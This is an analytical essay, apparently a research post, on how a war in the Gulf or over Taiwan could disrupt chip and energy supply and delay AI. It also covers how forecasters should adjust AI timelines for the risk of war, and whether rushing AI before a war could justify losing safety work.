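| Data centres in the Gulf | Attack, political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Money from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas revenue, caution | High | Medium to high |

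The closure affected electricity mainly through gas, since few countries generate much of their power from oil. It blocked about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30–40% of their electricity from gas. American gas prices stayed level because the country produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers couldn't buy more.

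Chip factories use a lot of electricity but spend little on it relative to their revenue. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024. At the average industrial price, this would have cost about $3 billion, or less than 3% of its revenue. Suppose Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, sells one for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000 of that. Electricity then makes up at most about $300, and doubling the price of power would add less than 1% to the price of the chip. Even if power prices rose tenfold, TSMC's power bill would be under 30% of its revenue, which a company with an operating margin above 50% could survive.

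That calculation shows that high prices wouldn't stop the factories, but a gas shortage still could. If Taiwan ran out of gas, its government would have to decide who got the remaining power. Epoch AI expects chip factories to be the last industrial customers to lose it, and thinks the United States might supply the gas. These are guesses about politics, but plausible ones, because both governments depend heavily on the chips.

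The same is true of helium, which chip factories use to cool silicon wafers and as an inert gas. The Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, mostly from Qatar. South Korea said it had enough in reserve to last through June. Hospitals need helium for MRI scanners and laboratories need it for superconducting magnets, but makers of AI chips can outbid nearly all of them, so a shortage would probably hurt other users before AI.

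Data centres that are already running are also fairly safe from high energy prices. Power for one Nvidia H100 chip costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while renting the chip out brings in more than $15,000. A planned data centre is easier to stop, because its owner hasn't yet paid for it. Epoch AI thinks that a 10–20% rise in total costs could stop some projects in Europe and Asia, especially those of smaller firms with weak finances. American sites might eventually take over much of that demand, though a shortage of grid connections could limit this.

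### Gulf data centres and Gulf money

The Gulf states had marketed themselves to technology companies as safe places with cheap energy. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. The one-gigawatt data centre is under construction for OpenAI's use and is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus.

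Epoch AI expected the region to lose more projects to fear of future attacks than to the attacks themselves. But it doubted that the Gulf would ever have held more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, since the region accounts for only about 2% of the world economy. Energy also costs more in the UAE than in the United States, and qualified workers are scarce there.

It treated the loss of funding as a greater concern. Gulf investments in AI had reportedly reached up to $300 billion in total, funded by oil and gas revenue that the war was cutting off. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could still export more than five million barrels of oil a day through pipelines, compared with the 20 million that used to pass through the strait. But the Gulf was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while total capital spending on AI looked likely to exceed a trillion dollars a year soon.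 Most of that spending comes from the cash flows of large American companies and from the global bond market.

The overall conclusion was that a long closure could slow the expansion of data centres but probably wouldn't derail it, unless the war escalated dramatically or caused a severe economic crisis.

### What had happened by November 2026

Seven months later, construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports some delays but no broad stoppages. Many of the delays came from parts shortages caused by a worldwide rush to build data centres, and others from the closure of the strait. An executive at a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* that work at Stargate UAE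 "never stopped". He has every reason to sound confident, but his claim fits the published schedule, under which the first 200 megawatts were still due before the end of 2026.

The data centres that Iran hit did much worse. In September, AWS said it still couldn't restore services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE. It had run out of ways to recover data that customers had left in Bahrain, and according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), it also couldn't restore access to data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones. An AI laboratory could lose work in the same way, although these weren't AI data centres. A company's models and data are easy to replace only if it made copies elsewhere before the attack.

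The war also changed plans for future data centres in the Gulf. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes plans to spread most of the UAE's five-gigawatt campus across the country. Officials were also considering air defences and underground buildings, while the first phase was to continue with some added protection. The UAE hadn't settled these plans, and Reuters couldn't establish how they would affect costs or completion dates. Dispersal and protection both cost money, and EnterpriseAM reports that insurance costs in the region had already risen sharply.

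Epoch AI may have been slightly too pessimistic about investment. Core42, the computing arm of the Emirati AI company G42, got $550 million in financing from HSBC in June and is more than tripling the capacity of a site in New York. On 2 November, the Emirati state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42 to use AI in its operations. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) presents this as a further stage in the country's move into AI. Money is also flowing into the Gulf. Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of investment there by 2030, although only $2 billion of that was new. These examples don't measure the total flow of Gulf money, and in the filing for its stock market listing in October, Anthropic didn't disclose how much of the company Gulf investors own.

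The verdict had therefore held by early November, though the Gulf is only a limited test of it. But the war had also stayed within the limits that Epoch AI assumed. There was no peace agreement, but the fighting since the spring had been less intense than in March and April. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about further investment in the region. If that caution lasts, developers will not start some data centres that they would otherwise have built. The effect will be hard to see, because unbuilt data centres are hard to count and these wouldn't have opened for years anyway.

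### How a war reaches companies and their staff

Iran also threatened whole companies and their backers. In late March its Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology companies and G42. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments, funds and firms in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran. He said a new "Persian Gulf Data Authority" would enforce this. These threats concern infrastructure and its backers more than individual employees, but a company can't easily ask engineers to work at a site that a government has threatened to attack.

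Historically, wars have taken far more scientists out of their usual research by other means. Governments recruit some for war work, as Germany did in the First World War when it assembled a team of leading chemists under Fritz Haber to develop poison gas. The team included seven past or future Nobel laureates. Other scientists and engineers emigrate. Many Russian technology workers, including many of the country's most important software developers, went abroad after the invasion of Ukraine, while Ukraine has barred men between 18 and 60 from leaving. Others change careers when research budgets shrink, and Ganguli and Waldinger warn that many of them never return to science.

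A war can also increase research. During the Second World War, the American government paid companies and universities for war-related research, and employment and new business in high-technology centres later grew as a result. AI would be an obvious candidate for such funding today. A war could therefore reduce the number of people working on AI in one country and increase it in another, or move researchers from commercial products to military ones without changing their number.

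### What the loss of Taiwan would cut off

Unlike the Iran war, a war over Taiwan would affect the most important chip factories. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't warned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, Tim Cook, and Lisa Su*, Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC also packages nearly all AI chips, a step that joins processors and memory into a working unit.

A blockade would stop finished chips from leaving the island and fuel from arriving. Epoch AI was confident about the Iran war mainly because chipmakers are rich enough to outbid other buyers for gas and helium. That wouldn't help them in a blockade, because a navy could turn tankers back however much the chipmakers offered to pay. The factories also rely on foreign lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and on foreign engineers who help keep them running. Still, a blockade might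 leave the factories intact, and production could begin to recover once ships got through.

An invasion of Taiwan would probably do permanent damage. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that if fighting breaks out, one side or the other will destroy much of the island's chip industry. It adds that China probably wouldn't gain much by capturing what was left, because a good part of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in knowledge that a few individuals hold. Waldinger's research on dismissed scientists suggests that such a loss can last a long time.

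A war would also hurt AI by damaging the economy. A 2022 study commissioned by the chip industry projected that a severe disruption in Taiwan would reduce American output by 11%. A recession of that size would leave AI companies with fewer investors and customers. Epoch AI's argument that American companies can finance the build-out from their own profits would be much weaker if those profits collapsed.

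### Production in Arizona, Korea and China

TSMC has a factory in Arizona and Intel also makes chips in the United States, but neither would make the country self-sufficient. Tom's Hardware notes that advanced packaging remains concentrated in Taiwan, so some chips made in America still have to be sent there for finishing. American intelligence officials briefed the heads of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm on the danger to Taiwan in July 2023, but the large American technology companies did not substantially increase their commitments to buy domestic chips soon afterwards. Chips from Taiwan were better or cheaper, and no single buyer had much reason to pay for security that would also benefit everyone else.

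South Korea is home to SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three main makers of memory chips. AI systems need this memory, but it can't replace the processors TSMC makes. Samsung can also make advanced processors, but its factories, like Intel's, have relied on materials from Taiwan that would take years to replace. South Korea also imports its gas by sea, so a war that spread across the region could leave its factories short of power.

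Chinese factories would probably suffer less from the war itself, unless the United States bombed them, but their chips aren't yet very competitive, and China relies on Taiwan for much of its compute. The forum post therefore suggests that the United States might keep a good part of its lead even if everyone has fewer chips, since it would almost certainly stop selling them to China. That depends on how quickly each country expands its own production, which the post says needs proper modelling. The post also raises the possibility that Taiwan's factories survive and become part of a settlement in which the United States gives China better access to advanced chips in return for peace.

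### Why the delay estimates run from 20 months to 15 years

Published estimates of the delay differ widely, largely because they measure different things. The forum post cites a report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion's prediction that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

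The 20-month figure refers only to technology, and a rival could learn to make a chip as good as TSMC's but still make very few of them. The 15-year figure refers to production volume after the loss of Taiwan's whole chip industry, including the smaller companies that supply special materials to factories elsewhere. Replacing all of that would cost trillions of dollars, and a new factory takes several years to build.

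The two estimates also make different assumptions about TSMC's engineers. A new factory loses money until its engineers learn how to produce a high proportion of working chips, and TSMC has been unusually good at this. The pessimistic case assumes that its engineers are dead, trapped or unwilling to work, so others have to relearn much of what they knew. If several thousand of them reached Arizona, Japan or South Korea, the recovery could be much faster. Evacuating engineers might shorten the delay more than protecting the factories would, although a democratic government would find it hard to announce such a plan without alarming the people who had to stay behind.

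The 15-year prediction also dates from 2022, before TSMC's Arizona factory began production, and it covers chips of every kind, including those in cars and washing machines. AI companies would need only a small part of the remaining supply, and they could pay more for it than most other customers. The shortage would probably be shorter for AI than for the economy as a whole, unless governments reserved the surviving output for weapons and essential services.

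Existing chips would keep working, so neither figure translates directly into a delay for AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 100 units of AI compute and its factories add 100 units a year. Without a war, the stock would double in 12 months. If a war cuts production by 90% for 20 months and the factories then return to their old rate, the stock doubles after 30 months, 18 months late. If production instead stays at 10 units a year, doubling takes ten years.

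This example leaves out chips wearing out, which would make things worse, and better software, which would let researchers do more with the chips they have. It also assumes that the data centres survive and that their owners can still pay to run them. Under those conditions, even the bleakest forecast for Taiwan implies many years of slow growth in compute, not an end to AI research.

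## How forecasters have counted the risk of disruption

If a war could delay AI by years, anyone who publishes a date for AI's arrival should say whether the date allows for one. Many forecasters don't. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome under some assumption, for instance that no war, pandemic or depression interrupts the work. An all-things-considered forecast gives the probability of the outcome with those dangers taken into account. A builder may be 95% sure of finishing a house by June if the weather holds, but only 70% sure overall. Both figures can be right, but a family deciding when to give up its old flat needs the 70% figure.

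In 2001, Yudkowsky forecast a Singularity between 2008 and 2010, assuming that world events would continue more or less as usual. Some of the best-known forecasts of 2026 make a similar assumption.

### What the published timelines assume

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. The group's forecasts centre on a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. For a long time the group did not make clear whether it was forecasting the real world or a world without interruptions. It acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its supplementary documents implied the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but that its members had not thought much about this and some were assuming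 the forecasts excluded such slowdowns.

In August 2026 they said that their dates now describe what will happen if AI advances "as fast as is technically feasible". They consider this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. They give government intervention as an example of what the dates leave out, but they don't mention war. Their wording doesn't clearly exclude it, since a world that had lost its best chip factories could still be advancing AI as fast as is technically feasible with what remained. Still, the natural reading is that the forecasts leave out war too.

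Each forecaster also publishes a version confusingly called "all-things-considered". Eli Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown faults in the group's model and for shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thinks the model is too confident, so he lowers its chance of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. These adjustments account for what the model omits about the technology, and none of the listed reasons is a war. The forecasts are therefore still conditional, and Halstead's 60% is not the overall chance that an Automated Coder will exist by January 2030, because it leaves out the effects of wars and new laws.

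Metaculus takes the other approach. Its question about the date of artificial general intelligence does not assume that the world stays at peace. Forecasters who want a good score have to allow for anything that could cause a delay, so the result is all-things-considered in principle. The median does not show how many of them considered a conflict over Taiwan before entering a date. If Metaculus gives a later date than the AI Futures Project, part of the gap may come from the risk of war and regulation, and the two groups may disagree about the technology less than it appears.

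### An attempt to multiply the risks

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) explicitly included disruption in their forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they wrote for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They set a high bar for transformative AGI, requiring AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions that the world would have to meet by 2043, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%.

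Five of the conditions concern technology. Their estimated probabilities are 60% for finding the right algorithms, 40% for finding a way for AI to learn faster than humans do, 16% for low enough running costs, 60% for cheap and capable robots, and 46% for a huge expansion in chips and electricity. The other five concern events that could delay the work past 2043.

| Possible cause of derailment | Chance of avoiding it |
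|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| War | 70% |
| Pandemics | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |
| All five together | 38% |

The estimated 30% chance of derailment by war comes from multiplying a 40% chance of a severe war by a 75% chance that such a war would cause a long enough delay.

Disruption accounts for little of the paper's low forecast. The probabilities of the five technological conditions multiply to about 1.1%, so even if the world were certain to avoid every war, pandemic, depression and restrictive law, the chance of success would be only about 1%. Removing only the risk of war raises the forecast from 0.4% to 0.6%. A reader could reject the 0.4% forecast and still accept the paper's assumptions about war.

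Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, but they defended the method because each of their probabilities depends on the conditions before it. For example, they assumed that a world approaching transformative AI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world. They also assumed that such a world would face a higher risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics, but a lower risk of natural pandemics.

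A critic who debated the paper with them objected that a war makes AI harder to build but not impossible, and that unexpected success in one area can make up for trouble in another. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. That gives one in 32, when the true chance is one in two. He also complained that the list included considerations that tend to delay AI but left out others that tend to bring it forward.

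The multiplication is correct if the probabilities are conditional, but conditional probabilities are hard to estimate because delays add up. Suppose AI would otherwise arrive in 2035, and that a war and a depression would each delay it by five years. Either event alone would delay it to 2040, still before the 2043 deadline, but both would delay it to 2045. If each has an independent 30% chance, the chance of missing the deadline is 9%. A forecaster who assumes that either event alone is enough to miss it will put the chance at 51%.

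Another reader thought it odd to assume that nobody could build transformative AI without TSMC, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had not assumed this. They expected the loss of TSMC to cause a delay of a few years, while Nvidia bid for space in Samsung's factories and adapted its designs to them, and while chipmakers built new factories to replace the lost output. If transformative AI was most likely to arrive in the five or ten years before 2043, a delay of that length might have a 50% chance of pushing it past that deadline. Using 50% instead of the paper's 75% would raise the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 80%, although a severe war could do other damage.

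Their reply shows that the odds of derailment depend heavily on the gap between the expected date of AGI and the deadline. The paper advises readers who think AGI is only five to ten years away to lower their estimate of those odds, because an early arrival leaves plenty of time to recover from a shock before the 2043 deadline.

Nobody can score the forecast until 2043, but by 2026 its technological half looked far too pessimistic. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. Automating software work is much less demanding than automating nearly all work. But anyone who accepts both Halstead's 80% chance of an Automated Coder by 2035 and the forecast's 0.4% by 2043 must expect eight years of automated programming to do almost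 nothing for robotics, running costs or the rest of AI research. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought they disagreed with their critic mainly about how fast AI would improve itself, and the evidence since then has favoured the critic.

Their treatment of war has held up better, because it makes sense to consider each shock separately and say what it would have to do to change the answer. But their figure of 70% doesn't apply to other deadlines. If someone expects AI around 2030 and is asked about 2030, a delay of two or three years is usually enough to change the outcome.

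### The chance of a war over Taiwan

Scenario writers who include a war over Taiwan tend to make it a result of AI. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leadership considers an invasion or a blockade because the United States has more compute. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes another scenario, in which China blockades the island as late as 2034 in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. The post argues that a war could easily come earlier, for reasons that predate the AI race. China has been building landing barges and practising with civilian ferries, and its frequent exercises around Taiwan would let it start a blockade quickly. The Chinese military reportedly wants to be ready for a conflict by 2027, its centenary, although that doesn't mean China has decided to attack.

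The post accepted models that leave out such events, but argued that forecasters should say so clearly and, if the events are reasonably likely, estimate how likely. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 statement tells readers that its dates are conditional, but the group still gives no probability for the condition.

The post responded to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. With Lifland's settings, it forecast an Automated Coder in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034, which left years for a war to come first. Kokotajlo replied that this was a misleading lesson to draw and linked to a graph of his own and Lifland's timelines. The author apologised and changed the text to say that only some of the forecasters had median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s. Another commenter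 thought the dispute hardly mattered, because both men's forecasts implied at most about a 27% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2028. A war in early 2027 would therefore probably come first on either view.

At the time of the post, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, gave about a 22% chance of China invading Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought 22% might be a bit high and had bet accordingly. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, a market with about a thousand traders, showed 32% in March and 35% on 19 April 2026.

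Time has passed since then without an invasion, which lowers the figure a little. If the risk is spread evenly, a 35% chance between mid-April 2026 and the end of 2029 is about 11% a year, or about 31% from early November 2026 to the end of 2029. This adjusts the April price only for the passage of time, and news since April could justify a higher or lower number.

Manifold's traders gave one particular invasion nearly a 40% chance of happening in less than four years. That is very high, given that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of any severe war over about twenty years at 40%. The traders may be too pessimistic, or they may think the danger is concentrated in the next few years.

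Professional forecasters don't agree with one another either. According to a comment beneath the Manifold market, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, estimated in 2025 that there was a 43% chance of an attempted invasion by 2030, with individual answers from 20% to 70%. The outcome is hard to forecast partly because it depends on what each government expects the others to do. One commenter on the Taiwan post complained that analysts ignore the island's own options, which include long-range cruise missiles and perhaps a revival of the secret nuclear programme it gave up in the 1980s. Another replied that trying to acquire nuclear weapons would make war highly probable.

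An AI forecaster needs the probability of a serious interruption in the supply of chips, which none of these numbers quite measures. The Manifold market follows a Metaculus question about invasion, and the post's author doubts that a blockade would count, though a blockade could stop the supply just as well. Other markets gave higher odds for a more limited conflict. A forecaster who thinks 31% is too high for an invasion might therefore still accept it for an interruption in supply.

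The chance that a war comes before AI depends as much on the length of the AI timeline as on the yearly risk of war. Lifland's settings left roughly five years before an Automated Coder, and at 11% a year the chance of an invasion in that time is about 44%. Kokotajlo's later median of mid-2028 is about twenty months from November 2026, and the chance over that period is about 18% at the same yearly risk.

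### Lost chips against military research

A forecaster also needs to know whether a war would slow AI at all, since military funding might speed it up. In Manifold's market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, people bet on whether the damage to the chip supply or the boost from military research would have the larger effect. In December 2025, the market probability that a war would shorten timelines was 18%.

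Only about fifteen people had traded, so the figure is little more than a small poll. One trader expected a war over Taiwan to be too short for military research to outweigh the disruption to chip supply, and said the expectation of an invasion was already encouraging work on drones. Another thought a war would devastate the chip factories.

The market's outcome is also hard to judge. If war breaks out before Metaculus's question on the date of AGI closes, the market's creator will use that question to measure AI timelines. If there is no war, the market is void. One trader objected that nobody can observe what would have happened without the war, and a change in the Metaculus forecast is an imperfect substitute. Metaculus forecasters who saw the war coming would already have moved their dates, so the outbreak itself might move them only slightly. An unrelated breakthrough in the same month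 could hide the war's effect altogether.

A related Manifold market, *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030, what will FLOP/s per dollar*, is about how much computing a dollar spent on the best AI chips will buy ten years after an invasion, compared with just before it. Traders gave about a 19% chance that a dollar would buy less than before and about a 71% chance that it would buy at least twice as much. The question concerns something measurable, but the market had about five traders, so it deserves even less weight. Computing could also be cheaper after ten years even if chips were severely scarce in the first few.

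The 18% concerns the direction of war's effect, not its size, so it does not mean that the effect is small.

### Adjusting a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive by a certain year if there is no war. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a war will come first, and that if it does, the chance of transformative AI by that year drops to 20%. Her all-things-considered forecast averages the two cases according to how likely they are:

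0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 40% + 4% = 44%.

In general, if a is the forecast without war, b the forecast with war and w the chance of war, the result is

(1 − w) × a + w × b = a − w × (a − b).

The adjustment equals the chance of war multiplied by how far war would lower the forecast, here 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points. Even if war made AI impossible by the chosen year, a 20% chance of war could lower the forecast only from 50% to 40%. The next table shows the results for other values, starting from the same 50%. The chances of war come from the range of Sentinel's answers and the updated Manifold price, and the effects of war are invented.

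| Chance of war first | AI impossible by that year if war comes | 20% chance if war comes | 35% chance if war comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 44% | 47% |
| 31% | 35% | 41% | 45% |
| 43% | 29% | 37% | 44% |
| 70% | 15% | 29% | 40% |

The forecast for the war case can include the possibility that war speeds up AI. Suppose there is an 18% chance that a war would raise the probability of AI by the chosen year to 60%, and an 82% chance that it would cut the probability to 11%. The average is still about 20%, so the final answer is still 44%.

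The simple calculation exaggerates the war's effect because it treats the war as if it came at the start of the period. A war in 2029 can't delay an AI system that arrived in 2028. If the chance of an invasion by the end of 2029 is 31%, the chance of AI by then is 50%, and AI's possible arrival dates are spread evenly over the period, the chance that war comes before AI averages only about 16% across those dates. If a war that came first would prevent 60% of those arrivals by the end of 2029, as in the worked example, the adjusted forecast is about 45%, compared with 41% in the table.

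The adjustment may also need to be larger because AI itself could make war more likely, as the scenario writers assume and as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought. Market prices give the chance of war averaged over all the ways the next few years might go. If AI does make war more likely, the risk is higher than that average in the futures where AI is about to arrive.

The adjustment applies only to a conditional forecast. Someone who lowers a 50% figure from Metaculus to 44% to account for a war over Taiwan has counted the war twice. To compare the 50% with a figure from the AI Futures Project, they would first have to remove the risk of war from it. If the 50% already includes a 20% chance of a war that cuts the probability by three-fifths, the equivalent forecast assuming no war would be about 57%.

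Better estimates of b would help more than more precise arithmetic. The Taiwan post called for models of AI progress during a war, and the AI Futures Project now has some of what such models need. Its August 2026 model simulates the training runs of the leading AI system, so it can estimate the effect of having less compute. The group mentions this as a way to study policies that would slow AI, and a forecaster could study the loss of Taiwan's factories in much the same way.

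### What six percentage points change

A fall from 50% to 44% in the chance that transformative AI arrives by a chosen year modestly changes the value of particular projects, but is not in itself a reason to put more or less effort into AI. A safety project that is useful only if AI arrives by that year loses 12% of its expected value. One that needs longer, and is useful only if AI arrives later, gains 12%, because the chance of a later arrival or none rises from 50% to 56%. Funders can rarely predict to within a factor of two how well a research project will work, so a 12% change should seldom affect their decision unless two projects were already close.

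On the same numbers, reducing the chance of war by one percentage point would add 0.3 points to the chance of AI by the chosen year, so preventing a war is a poor way to speed up AI. The deaths a war would cause are a far better reason to prevent it. The 31% also cannot be used in the timing rule, because an invasion of Taiwan would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

People who can change their plans later may not need the adjusted figure of 44%, which combines a 50% chance if peace holds with a 20% chance if war comes. A researcher who can switch projects within a few months could plan for peace now and prepare a different plan in case war begins. Someone signing a ten-year data centre lease or choosing a six-year doctorate has to commit before knowing whether war will come, and should use the 44%.

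## Whether a delay caused by war would be a loss

A war that holds up transformative AI for five years would kill people and ruin economies, but the delay itself could be harmless or even useful. If AI turns out as well as it would have done earlier, humanity's long-term prospects are about the same. They are worse if the war makes AI turn out worse, or if nobody ever builds it. People who die in those five years do lose a great deal, which is why Bostrom counts waiting as a loss in his models for people now alive.

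The argument for finishing transformative AI before a war starts therefore needs four premises: an interruption is likely, it would last a long time, AI would turn out worse afterwards or never arrive, and extra effort now could finish the work first. The first two have some support, since forecasters take the possibility of an invasion of Taiwan seriously and losing its chip factories could hold back AI for years, but the last two are much weaker.

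### How much safety a rush may cost

Let w be the chance that a war interrupts an unrushed project, and r the chance that civilisation then recovers far enough to build superintelligence. Let q be the chance that AI goes well, which may differ between a rushed project, an unrushed one and one that people finish after a recovery. Rushing pays only if

q(rushed) > (1 − w) × q(unrushed) + w × r × q(after recovery).

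The right-hand side adds up the two ways an unrushed project can end well. Either no war interrupts it, or a war does and people later recover and succeed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that w is 20%, r is 95%, and AI has an 85% chance of going well both without a war and after a recovery. The right-hand side is then 84.15%, so rushing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of AI going well by less than about 0.9 percentage points. If r is only 60%, the limit rises to about 6.8 points. The table shows how these limits change if the war makes AI safer or more dangerous.

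| Chance of recovery | AI goes well after recovery: 90% | 85% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below zero | 0 | 3.0 points |
| 95% | below zero | 0.9 points | 3.7 points |
| 60% | 6.2 points | 6.8 points | 8.6 points |

Where the limit is below zero, a rush would have to make AI safer to be worthwhile.

These limits are easier to judge as lengths of time. In the earlier worked example, safety work reduces the risk from AI by a little under 10% a year. If that risk would be 15% at the planned launch, finishing about seven months early would reach the 0.9-point limit, and finishing almost four years early would reach the 6.8-point limit.

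### Whether extra effort could finish first

The inequality is biased towards rushing because it assumes that a rushed project always finishes before the war. If the rushed project finishes in time in only half of the cases where war would have interrupted the slower one, the two limits fall to about 0.5 and 3.8 points.

Even that may be generous, since nobody knows when a war will start. Finishing six months sooner helps only if the war would have begun during those six months, because otherwise it would interrupt both projects or neither. The w in the inequality should therefore be the chance of war within those six months, given that none has come before. At the 11% a year that Manifold's prices implied for an invasion of Taiwan, w would be about 5.5%.

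With w at 5.5%, rushing is rarely worthwhile. In the example, losing six months of safety work lowers the chance of AI going well by about 0.8 percentage points. If AI would go equally well before and after the war, rushing is worthwhile only if about one such war in six would stop humanity from ever building it, and an invasion of Taiwan is very unlikely to do that. If civilisation always recovers, rushing is worthwhile only if the war would cut the chance of AI going well from 85% to about 71%, nearly doubling the risk that it goes badly.

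A nuclear war could do far more lasting damage, but it is less likely. In 2022, Metaculus's professional forecasters put the chance at 0.35% a year. At that rate, finishing six months early would be worth only about 0.15 percentage points, even if such a war always ended humanity's chances. Someone who expects full-scale nuclear war at 5% a year, and thinks humanity would not recover in two cases out of five, could barely justify the rush.

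Few people can bring transformative AI forward by six months. When the industry spends a trillion dollars a year, a donor's million dollars pays for about half a minute of that spending. A government or a leading company could do more, but its rivals might speed up in response, and then everyone would lose safety work.

Building superintelligence before a war doesn't guarantee safety from that war. If superintelligence takes ten years to make the world peaceful, a war in that time could still destroy the systems and the people who know how to align them.

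### Recovery after a collapse

The value of r matters most for a war that destroys industrial civilisation. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead guessed that recovery from a catastrophe with hundreds of millions of deaths is "significantly more likely than not", but he called the probability highly uncertain. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed at most about 5% of the world's population. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before the rapid scientific progress of recent centuries, so we can't tell from it whether such progress would survive a comparable shock.

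Beckstead compared humanity to someone tending a sapling without knowing how saplings work. That person would find it hard to be sure that cutting off 40% of the branches would leave the tree's eventual height unchanged. The historians he consulted disagreed about how much luck progress requires. David Christian thought that some form of industrialisation was essentially inevitable, whereas Joel Mokyr thought that Europe's unusual scientific culture was necessary and that without it no one would have invented digital computers.

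The video channel A Happier World summarises a more hopeful account from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. If a catastrophe killed 99% of people, the 80 million survivors would have many machines and books to learn from. They would probably industrialise again, though it might take centuries, and a shortage of easily mined coal could make it much harder. The channel also gives the example of Hiroshima, which regained its population within a decade of the atomic bombing. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, so its recovery is weak evidence about what would follow a global collapse.

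Recovery could be very slow and still succeed. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that survivors who could share innovations and grew as fast as early farmers did would regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. If natural catastrophes carry a one-in-10,000 risk of extinction per century, as Ord estimates, they would end humanity in about 2% of recoveries that long. The bigger danger in a long recovery may come from weapons that survive the collapse, or from a regime that uses them to make its rule permanent.

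Fighting could also continue after the first nuclear exchange. The forum post *How will a nuclear war end* argues that if a war is too small to cause immediate collapse, the combatants might be able to keep fighting through a nuclear winter, when countries would most need to cooperate over food.

This research doesn't give a precise value for r. Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse would lead to extinction, called her work a first step, and *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* says that writers rarely define recovery. For the inequality, recovery has to mean regaining the ability to build superintelligence, so a prosperous farming society that never made another computer would not count.

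### Whether AI would go better after the war

Commenters argued about this under a LessWrong fundraising post by the Singularity Institute (2011). One thought nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone at once but could cripple civilisation too badly for a good Singularity ever to follow. The commenter added that people in an unstable society would be less likely to take precautions with advanced technology, and estimated that nuclear war lowered the chance of a good outcome by 0.1% to 1%.

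That range already accounts for the chance that there is no nuclear war. Another participant calculated what the range implies if nuclear war has a one-in-five chance of happening and AI would otherwise have a one-in-four chance of going well. On those assumptions, a nuclear war would prevent an otherwise good outcome in 2% to 20% of cases.

Another commenter replied, with regret, that a catastrophe humanity survived would probably reduce existential risk, because people would have more time to think about the dangers while they rebuilt, but thought that trying to start a war for this reason was "not a winning strategy". The first commenter doubted that the extra time would help much, since detailed thinking about a distant technology may achieve little before a credible research programme exists. The war might also make it harder for people to think clearly.

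Brian Tomasik gave further reasons for doubt in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). He argued that catastrophes cause dislocation, which makes conflict more likely, and that governments in conflict develop technology faster, accept more risk and cooperate less. His main example is nuclear weapons, which the United States, the Soviet Union, India, Pakistan and Israel all built because of wars or international rivalries. The Manhattan Project alone employed more than 130,000 people.

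Tomasik accepted that an economic setback might leave more time for reflection, but thought that faster progress brings prosperity, which lets more people reflect, and may improve their ability to monitor technology. He found the overall effect very unclear. He also considered whether a catastrophe might frighten countries into cooperating, as the Second World War led to the United Nations, but thought that wars more often lead to further wars.

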